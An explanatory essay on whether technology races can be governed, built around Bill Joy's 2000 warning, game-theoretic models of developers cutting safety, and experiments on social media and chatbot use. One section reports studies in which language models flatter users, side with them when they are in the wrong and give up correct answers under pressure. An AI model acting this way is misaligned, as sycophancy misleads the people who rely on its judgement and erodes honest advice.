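# Whether the race between technological development and human values can be governed

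## Joy's claim and what it would take to test it

A technology race is a contest in which being first or ahead brings an advantage, so the best pace for each company, laboratory or state depends on the pace of its rivals. People have long asked whether such races can be governed when the technology is weapons. In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy asked the same question about ordinary commerce in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Salon (2000) reported that he now wanted people to slow down "the technological race", and described him as the principal designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and a lead developer of the programming language Java.

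His essay concerned genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. Joy thought self-replication set them apart. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, an engineered organism or a tiny machine that copies itself could go on spreading after its maker lost control of it.

### What Joy wrote

Joy had tried out the argument in October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads* (1999), Joy said that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had one great advantage, which was that making them often took large works, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The powerful technologies of the next century, Joy said, would be small, portable and usable by small groups. The *Wired*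 essay added that governments had developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories for military ends, while companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for markets.

The point about size bears on control because inspectors can look for a uranium plant, whereas ideas "can be freely copied", in Joy's words as quoted by the magazine Reason. The point about companies concerns motive. A government can order its own weapons programme to stop, but nobody in particular decides how fast a market moves.

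Joy wrote that the future would be much less dangerous if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was heading. Without such agreement, he could easily imagine an arms race over the new technologies, like the one over the old ones. He called this perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took place during a war against an "implacable enemy". In 2000 there was no such enemy. Joy wrote that we are driven instead by "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive ...".

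Joy wrote that an arms race could develop, that it would be hard to end, and that its drivers this time lie in ourselves. He did not write that humanity is in an arms race against its own desires, since desire is one of the things that would keep the race going.

Joy also wrote that he believed we all wish our "collective values, ethics, and morals" could determine the course. The 1999 talk makes a similar point, that science supplies possibilities but no useful limits, so the choices should come from spiritual, artistic and ethical values. Joy gave no evidence that people share such values, or that those who do would agree on what to give up.

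Joy proposed relinquishment, which means deliberately leaving a technology undeveloped, or certain knowledge unsought, because it is too dangerous. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, shared his fear but preferred regulation across borders. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, disputed Joy's line that we are moving with "no plan, no control, no brakes" and looked to society at large for that control. Joy did not think relinquishment would be simple. It would need verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, on a scale no treaty had attempted. Verification would need transparency, since inspectors have to be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and companies would have to give up some of their secrets and individuals some of their privacy. Scientists and engineers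 would also have to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy later made the programme more concrete in *The Washington Post*. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had argued the other side in a debate with him at Davos in 2001, quoted the list in *The New York Review of Books*. Its five first steps were an oath for scientists, technologists and corporate leaders; an international body to examine dangers in public; stricter liability, which would force companies to insure against the consequences of their products; international control of knowledge judged too dangerous to sell; and relinquishment of what it would be better never to have. Dyson also observed that nothing remotely like a self-replicating nanomachine had yet appeared. That counts against Joy's sense of the timetable but not against his account of the drivers, since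 people can race towards something that turns out to be far away.

### Wants and values

Habits and desires can conflict with values only if people can want one thing and value another. For this question, it is useful to define wants as the desires people show by buying, using or working on something. Values are what people endorse on reflection, including how they would like everyone to behave. Someone who drives to work and votes for a limit on car emissions shows a want by driving and a value by voting, and can be sincere in both.

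Such a driver's behaviour has at least two possible explanations. She may want to drive less whatever her neighbours do, but fail to break the habit. Or she may be willing to drive less only if others do too, because cutting back alone would disrupt her morning without improving the air. The two cases look alike from outside, but in the first she needs help changing her own behaviour, and in the second she needs an agreement with other people. Joy's list includes both kinds of cause. Habits and desires belong to the individual, while an economic system and a competitive need to know concern a person's position among others.

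Joy came close to drawing this line himself when he spoke to Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), the same year as the essay. He described a kind of problem in which each individual behaves rationally and reasonably but the combined effect is unacceptable. His example was the environment, where everybody consumes some materials and energy, and the total damages the atmosphere and drives species extinct. He thought the new technologies added a more direct threat because a single actor could do harm on the same scale. He was less worried about a film villain than about a "normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen.

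That second threat does not require a race. Suppose that 100 laboratories, none of them competing, could each cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one. The chance that all 100 avoid it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Competition could raise each laboratory's risk, but removing competition would not bring the risk to zero. A finding that rivalry makes developers careless would therefore support only part of what Joy feared.

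### Races, with numbers

A small example makes the part about rivalry easier to examine. Two companies, A and B, are working on the same powerful product. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to spend another year on safety tests ("careful") or release at once ("fast"). The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered, with A's payoff first.

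| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are careful, they share a market for a sound product. If both are fast, they share the same market but run a serious risk of an accident that would ruin it. If only one is fast, that one takes the market.

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose to be fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. It is also a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Game theorists call this pattern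 the prisoner's dilemma.

Changing a single number, so that the company that is fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, turns the example into a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the other does. The payoff might fall because courts hold the company liable for accidents or because customers distrust an untested product. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, since 3 beats 2, but still prefers to be fast if B is fast, since 1 beats 0. There are two equilibria, one with both fast and one with both careful, and the careful one holds if both companies expect it.

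How firmly they must expect it depends on the temptation. Write *T* for the payoff of being fast alone, and *p* for the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* to A on average. Being fast is worth *Tp* + (1 − *p*). Careful is the better choice when

*p* > 1 / (4 − *T*), provided that *T* is below 3.

With *T* at 2, A has a reason to wait only if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. With *T* at 2.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident of that, and with *T* at 2.9, more than 90 per cent confident. Once *T* reaches 3, A has no reason to wait, however confident it is that B will hold back.

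Joy's proposals change different parts of this model. Liability lowers *T*. Transparency and verification raise *p* if the other company really is holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between states to build superintelligent AI, distinguishes verification from commitment because verification doesn't change the payoffs, and each side would still defect if the other did. Verification can therefore enable cooperation in a coordination game where mistrust would otherwise prevent it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves nothing. Being able to detect a breach matters more in a repeated game, because each side can respond to the other speeding up by doing the same.

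The grid also omits payoffs for bystanders who would suffer from an accident and patients who would benefit from an earlier cure. An outcome that suits both companies may therefore be too fast or too slow for the public.

An arms race is a race between hostile parties, each of which builds up because the other does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union as its model, and warns that an AI arms race could lead down a hazardous path even though this would be in no country's interest. Two companies competing for the same customers are in a race, but not an arms race. A company that loses a market can try another, and it operates under a government that can impose the same rules on its rivals. States have no such authority above them, and a state that falls behind may fear for its survival.

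One kind of contest can nevertheless turn into the other, as Joy expected, and rhetoric may contribute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a self-fulfilling cycle in which competitive rhetoric justifies the very behaviour that creates insecurity. It attributes the rhetoric to technology companies, which gain from light oversight and play up fears of foreign rivals, and to zero-sum bias, a tendency to see a situation as more competitive than it is. In the example, two parties may be in the game where *T* is 2 but believe that *T* is 4, and they would then behave exactly as if it were. Still, a rivalry may be real even if a company has an interest in exaggerating it.

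### Three questions

Joy's claim breaks into three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

If people's wants do not conflict with their values, fast development may be what they both desire and endorse, and the case for slowing it would have to rest on mistakes about the danger, not on any conflict within or between people. The conduct of companies is a poor guide to whether such a conflict exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reports an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free, locally and temporarily, to make uncompetitive choices. If he is right, the fact that a product is everywhere is weak evidence that its makers, or even its users, would have chosen a world full of it.

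Testing whether competition makes developers take more risk means comparing a developer with rivals to the same developer without them, because curiosity, greed and carelessness exist in monopolies too. Competition might even make developers safer, if customers punish accidents severely enough and can buy from someone else.

Joy told Walker that if everyone could agree that there was no need to rush, much of the danger and recklessness might go away. He added that society lacked the institutions for this, and that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture. His hope is much more plausible if developers and states are in a coordination game than if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that arms races with the structure of a coordination game, which it calls trust dilemmas, are relatively common between states, because weapons use up resources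 that could have served other goals. This is a reason to look for such games, but it doesn't prove that any particular race is one.

No single kind of evidence answers all three. Records of what people buy and use show what they want, but only among the options on sale and at the prices asked. Surveys get closer to values, though respondents have nothing at stake and their answers may change with the wording. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when sensible developers would cut safety work. They cannot supply the true numbers for the grid. In an experiment or a role-play, a researcher can add or remove a rival and watch what changes, but the players usually stand to lose very little. Data from established industries involve real firms and losses, and a good comparison can separate competition from other causes. Applying those findings to an unprecedented hazard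 still requires an inference from familiar ones.

The conduct of AI developers is the evidence closest to the present case, but it is hard to interpret because the leading companies are few, they all have rivals, and nobody can observe how one of them would have behaved without rivals. A historical case of restraint can refute the claim that restraint is impossible. It is much weaker evidence of how often restraint succeeds, because projects that nobody started leave little record and some abandoned technologies may have been worth little to those who gave them up. The texts of agreements among rivals show what the parties were willing to promise, but testing whether a promise slowed anyone down would require knowing what the signatories had planned to do without it.

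## Studies of what people choose and what they say they value

Joy listed habits and desires among the forces that drive new technology, and hoped that shared values could steer it instead. If wants and values diverge, researchers should find people who use a product they would rather nobody had, or who use it more than they planned. The most careful studies look at social media, because economists can attach real money to the decision to keep or drop an app. Experiments on AI are newer and mostly look at chatbots that flatter their users.

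### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited more than 1,000 American college students. They measured what an app is worth to a person when everyone else has it and, separately, what its existence is worth to that person. The TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram sample had 235 users but only 25 non-users.

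The researchers began by asking users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. A computer would later draw a random offer for a selected student. If the offer exceeded her stated minimum, she would deactivate and receive the offer. Otherwise she would keep her account and receive nothing. This gave her a reason to answer truthfully, because overstating her minimum could make her miss an offer she wanted, and understating it could commit her to one she didn't. TikTok users needed $55 on average and Instagram users $47, and roughly nine in ten users needed at least some payment.

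Next, the students imagined that the researchers had also offered money to everyone else taking part at their university. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as expected for products that are more useful when friends use them. Finally, each student chose for the whole group, including themselves. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred that everyone deactivate. On average, users would pay $24 to have TikTok deactivated for everyone and $6 for Instagram, while non-users would pay $65 and $39.

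Needing $55 to leave TikTok and being willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave may look inconsistent, but the two answers compare TikTok with different alternatives. Write *u*(*x*, *X*) for how well off a student is, where *x* is 1 if she uses the app and 0 if she does not, and *X* is the share of other students who use it. Then

value of using the app = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = $55

value of the app's existence = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = −$24.

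If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her, and being the only one off it is worth $55 less, or −$79. She would therefore pay to stay on TikTok while everyone else uses it, but would also pay to have everyone, including herself, off it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The trap requires that non-users lose something when others use the product, but nobody has to be confused or weak-willed.

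The $39 from the second question completes the picture, if one assumes for simplicity that everyone who gets an offer leaves.

| The average TikTok user | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays** | −$24 | $39 |
| **She leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

She does better by staying whatever the others do, yet she would rather everyone left than everyone stayed. The two companies in the earlier example faced the same prisoner's dilemma. She would need an agreement that bound her as well as the others, because expecting them to leave would not be enough to make her leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this reading cautiously, since part of the $39 may come from the pleasure of being one of the few on campus who still have access.

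However, the averages obscure differences among users. The share of TikTok users who would leave only if paid fell from 92 per cent when others stayed to about 72 per cent when the researchers had asked others to leave as well. So a reliable promise that others would leave might have been enough for about a fifth of users to leave without payment.

To check whether the students were expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with 272 users of navigation apps, which one person can ignore without being left out. Those users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, so the method does not produce negative answers for every digital product.

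The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. No mass deactivation took place, because the researchers had made it conditional on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students and never came close. They concede that their wording came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram and navigation surveys put the chance of reaching the target at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app's existence more highly.

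The evidence is also firmer for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 to be rid of it, while the median Instagram user valued keeping it at $10. A minority with strong objections pulled Instagram's average value below zero.

*Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why users stayed on platforms they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram. A related experiment in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), supports the idea that an app's value depends on where other people are. People valued alternative social apps substantially more when a proposed American ban would take everybody off TikTok than when only one person left it.

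These results matter for which technologies get developed as well as how they are used. A company can raise demand by making its product better or by making it worse to be without it, and its sales figures may look the same either way. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which displays messages from Android phones in green, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. If that sells phones, a developer following demand will build more such features, although some buyers would prefer that the features did not exist.

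### Using more than one planned

People can also want something they do not value even without other people's influence. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe their 2020 experiment on how much social media use comes from failures of self-control. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and used an Android app to record their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

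For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the others. This lasting drop is a sign of habit, since using less for a while made it easier to keep using less. It does not by itself show that the habit was bad, because good habits, such as practising the piano, also become easier to continue.

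The other treatment tests self-control more directly. It let participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which they usually could not override immediately. People who always do what they planned have no use for such limits, but 89 per cent of those with access used the tool without being paid to. Average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. The effect did not fade, as it would have if people had only been trying out something new.

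Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that people would use social media 31 per cent less (48 fewer minutes a day) if they had no self-control problems. This reduction is larger than the effect of the limits because the limits were voluntary and could remove only part of the problem. The estimate also depends on the model, whereas the 22 minutes comes from directly comparing two groups. In their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add that people seem inattentive to how habits form and only partly aware of their self-control problems. If so, they will set limits that are too loose, which is one reason to expect the full effect of these problems to exceed the measured effect of the limits.

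The problem also varies widely between people. For 22 per cent of participants, lapses of self-control added less than ten minutes a day, and for 13 per cent they added more than 100. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so an ordinary button in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the experiment predates the spread of short videos, and reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

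People can overuse a platform and still benefit from it on balance. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of these lapses at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of what individual platforms are worth to American consumers run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. When the researchers paid people to cut down, participants' overall well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, but the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero.

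The large estimates of benefit also need correcting. When researchers ask how much one person would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays, the answer includes the loss from being left out, such as the $79 loss, as if it were a benefit of the product. The experiment on the collective trap shows that this can make a net loss look like a net benefit. Comparing $20 billion with $300 billion therefore doesn't show that social media is plainly worth having. The two experiments also measure different problems, and a time limit that stops one person's overuse leaves her just as exposed to being left out.

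### Chatbots that agree too much

One of the few things researchers have measured about what people want from AI is whether they like sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users to excess. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

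The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right and about 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, half apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with three-quarters after criticism.

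Whether the agreeable chatbot served people worse is partly a matter of judgement. The other two experiments used invented quarrels drawn from cases in which Reddit users had blamed the writer, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. The researchers deliberately sought ambiguous situations, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the results show only that people preferred approval to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over plain speaking.

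*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to a market choice. Five hundred people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot won 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to explain that it understood them best or was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The preference for flattery seems real and separate from usefulness, though nearly half chose another chatbot.

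People who choose flattering chatbots may not know that they are being flattered. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) could evidently recognise sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire, as they rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on the trait than others. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Flattery may be harder to recognise when it concerns one's own quarrel. To the extent that people mistake agreement for a fair hearing, their choice reflects an error about the product, and better information might change it.

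By contrast, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which respondents, asked what they value in AI, mentioned truthfulness most often. To see how people respond to an assistant that puts accuracy first, Naveed and Fain tested four versions of the same model. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the last no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 60 per cent and the most agreeable version 9 per cent.

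Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lower for respect than the most agreeable one, with averages of 3.66 and 4.47 out of 5, and were less satisfied with it. In a separate test, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's help, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

Naveed and Fain warn against concluding that people say they want truth but choose lies. They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in conversations about policy, so no participant picked a wrong answer over a right one. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed. An assistant that corrected people more gracefully might close much of the gap. The demand for flattery also had limits. Neither agreeable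 version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users a good deal.

OpenAI ran into that limit in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because users found it too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. This fits the mechanism that Cheng and colleagues suspect, in which developers train models to win users' immediate approval, users approve of agreement, and later models agree more. The episode also shows that users' complaints can reverse a change that their ratings had encouraged, but it offers little evidence about milder flattery that nobody notices enough to complain about.

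Products may also create some of the desire they satisfy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who had talked to a chatbot designed to seek a relationship became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 percentage points compared with people whose chatbot avoided one. Distress at parting from the chatbot was correlated with a stronger intention to seek such companionship. When a developer cites growing demand for AI companions, the companions themselves may have caused some of that demand.

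### Using a technology and wanting it to go slower

Cheng and colleagues cite surveys which found that nearly a third of American teenagers have serious conversations with AI instead of with people, and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. These figures show that people get something from AI, but not how fast they would like it to develop, since one person's use has no noticeable effect on the pace.

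Bursztyn and colleagues found the same for more ordinary goods. When they asked consumers hypothetical questions about products released in successive versions, a large share said they would like companies to release new versions less often. Consumers can hold that view and still buy the latest model, just as someone can drive to work and vote for a limit on car emissions.

Suppose a pollster asks a daily user of a chatbot whether AI companies should slow down, and she says yes. Her answer does not contradict her use of the chatbot, and it may express a value. But she gives up nothing by saying yes, and she may be imagining a slowdown that leaves her own chatbot as good as ever. To tell these possibilities apart, the pollster would have to include something she would give up, for instance by asking whether she would accept a two-year wait for a better assistant, or for a new medicine, in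 return for a stated reduction in the risk of accidents. The pollster would also have to tell her whether other countries would wait too.

The social media experiments give a rough check on how far to trust answers that commit people to nothing, because the same researchers asked both kinds of question. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, but 60 per cent chose to have it deactivated across their campus when the choice might be carried out. For Instagram, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 per cent chose deactivation. The questions differ, since a month without an app on one campus is a smaller change than a world without it. Still, people who said they disliked a platform also tended to be the ones who would pay to have it switched off. This suggests that polls show fairly well who objects to a technology, but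 are a poor guide to how many people would give something up to stop it.

### Whose standard

An objection to all this research is that it lets academics overrule the public. People use social media for hours a day and return to chatbots that comfort them. An outsider who calls this a want rather than a value may only be saying that he would have chosen differently. Most participants in the digital addiction study felt that their phones made their lives better. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want comfort that evening and think about apologising in the morning.

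The objection is weakest against the time limits. Participants set their own limits without being told how much use was too much, so the standard they fell short of was their own. One can still ask why an earlier plan should count for more than a later decision, but people who paid to keep the limits after living with them for weeks evidently preferred the plan. The time limits are the clearest case in these studies of people wanting one thing and valuing another.

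The collective trap study also uses people's own judgements, here about what everyone should do. It shows that people can want to keep an account and still wish the app did not exist, which refutes the argument that people must be glad of whatever they use. It is less certain that the wish is a considered value, since a student might only want to avoid feeling left out.

The objection applies fully to the chatbot experiments. The researchers decided that apologising more and feeling less certain were improvements, and participants never said beforehand which kind of answer they wanted. Coelho and Hale's respondents praised truthfulness, but it was a different group of people who gave a more accurate assistant lower ratings. To show a conflict within one person, a researcher would have to ask users in advance what kind of adviser they want, let them choose after trying several, and ask again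 some weeks later.

Even the stronger results give little support to Joy's hope that collective values could direct technological development. On TikTok, where the trap was clearest, 40 per cent of users did not choose to switch the app off for everyone, and many of them would have lost something they enjoyed. Shutting it down would free the majority but disadvantage the rest, so it would require a political decision, as ordinary political disagreements do.

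## Models of how competition reduces safety

Developers decide how much to test a product before release. To study how competition affects that decision, theorists specify what a developer wants, what it loses by being cautious and what it knows about its rivals, then work out what it would do with and without them.

Economists have modelled patent races in this way since the late 1970s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work and splits the decision to race into three parts: impatience, which would remain even without rivals; the harm an accident would do to others; and the contest itself.

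### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI, though they note that the model fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever arrives first. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety a team adds reduces its progress by one unit. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

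A team gets 1 if it wins and its technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner.

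Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A laboratory might know its budget and staff, for example, but not how hard the problem is. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team reduce its safety by a small amount ε.

Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. In that case its technology is more likely to fail by ε, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

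*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 the formula gives 1.5, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones take risks to stay in contention. (Participants in a laboratory race also took more risks when they were behind, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports.) In the example with *e* = 1, safety is *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1.5 is 1 on average, so the winner's safety averages one-half and the risk is 50 per cent.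 With *e* = 0.5, safety is *x*/1.5 and the risk is 33 per cent.

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the strongest team's lead over the second. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead, unless its lead is large enough to allow complete safety. The risk in the example is about 52 per cent at *e* = 1 and 30 per cent at *e* = 0.5.

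The same formulas give the risks for five teams.

| Risk of disaster at μ = 1.5 | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Enmity in this model measures what a team loses when a rival succeeds, not hatred, so a contract could change it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public-information case to study such a contract, in which developers promise in advance to share extraordinary profits.

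Less obviously, information can increase the risk. A team that knows nothing about capabilities chooses for the average case, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. If teams already know their own capabilities, making those capabilities public raises the risk slightly for bitter rivals and lowers it slightly for milder ones. Joy argued for transparency as a way to check an agreement. The teams in this model have no agreement and learn only who is ahead, so this result doesn't refute his argument.

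A higher μ also reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, but they suggest favouring lines of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

### More rivals

With five teams instead of two, the risk at *e* = 1 rises from 25 to 70 per cent when nobody has information. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by cutting safety, while the gain from moving ahead stays the same.

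However, adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and they rarely win against many competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

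They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, an executive can sincerely warn about a technology and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it.

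The same critical number determines whether restricting firms' resources, such as computing power, makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm may gain by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too.

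Applying such a model to a real industry requires deciding which companies count as rivals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. If all 47 had a chance of being first, the model would predict a much more dangerous race. But the OECD also calls the market highly oligopolistic, and a company that adapts last year's methods for a niche puts little pressure on the leaders. The model also assumes a fixed pool of resources, although new entrants often bring new investors. The case for mergers in these models concerns only the risk of catastrophe and leaves out what a dominant company might do with its power.

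### Short races and long ones

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers compete over many rounds and copy whoever does well. In the basic version, two developers compete for revenue *b* in each round and a large prize *B* at the end. A safe developer pays a cost *c* per round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves *v* times as fast, but has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also earns nothing in any round in which others discover its carelessness.

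The simulated population contains 100 developers. Some always act safely, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. The model calculates which behaviour prevails as developers imitate the more successful ones.

In a short race the final prize matters far more than revenue along the way. Two safe developers expect half the prize each. So do two unsafe ones, and they get it *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Both are better off being safe if 1 > *v*(1 − *r*), which means

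*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Measured in prizes per race at normal speed, safety earns ½ against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one, while carelessness earns *v*(1 − *r*) and *v*(1 − *r*)/2. If the two kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more only if ½ > 3*v*(1 − *r*)/2, which means

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

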